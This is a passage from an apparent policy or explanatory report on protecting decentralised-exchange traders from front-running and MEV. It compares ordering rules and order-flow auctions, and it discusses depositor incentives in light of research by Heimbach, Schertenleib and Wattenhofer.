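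ESMA considers time-based ordering a stronger defence against front-running than encryption, but it leads traders to compete on speed by paying to place their computers close to the nodes. Time-based ordering also does not stop every attack. Heimbach and colleagues found sandwich attacks on Tron, which orders trades by arrival, but none on Arbitrum, which does the same but also prevents outsiders from seeing the queue.

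**Returning MEV to users.** Order-flow auctions give users part of the profit that their trades create. If a searcher bids 90% of the 198 USDC arbitrage profit in the example pool and the user receives the whole bid, the user gets about 178 USDC. The auction itself does not prevent a sandwich attack, and the trade details it reveals to attract bids can help an attacker.

None of the four designs prevents wash trading, because a trader who controls both sides of a trade doesn't need to know about anyone else's order. The designs also do little against a trader who moves an oracle's price with genuine purchases.

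Adoption is uneven. Private channels now carry most DEX volume on Ethereum, and first-come, first-served queues are common on second-layer networks. In July 2025, ESMA said newer measures, including Flashbots' MEV-Share auction, had limited uptake or were at an early stage. Some hardware-based systems, including Solana's Block Assembly Marketplace, have spread since then.

A DEX that protects traders also needs people to deposit assets in its pools, and they may prefer a pool without protection because attacks generate extra fees. In the example pool with a 0.3% fee, a victim's 20,000 USDC purchase earns the depositors 60 USDC. The attacker's two trades add about 120 USDC, so depositors earn roughly three times as much as they would from the victim's purchase alone.

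*The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on DEXes* (Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer, 2023) models this conflict with sophisticated traders, who adjust for the risk of front-running, and retail traders, who do not. When retail traders supply less than 1% of orders, depositors do better in a protected pool, but often not by enough to make them move. When retail traders supply around 10%, depositors tend to stay in the unprotected pool. The model is a simplification, but it suggests that competition alone will not necessarily replace worse designs with better ones.

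Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer conclude that traders need to learn about front-running and that depositors need extra incentives to move to protected pools. The Commission's review could provide such an incentive if it led to a rule that licensed firms must check how well a DEX protects their clients. Those firms might then send more orders to protected pools, and depositors could move there to earn the fees.
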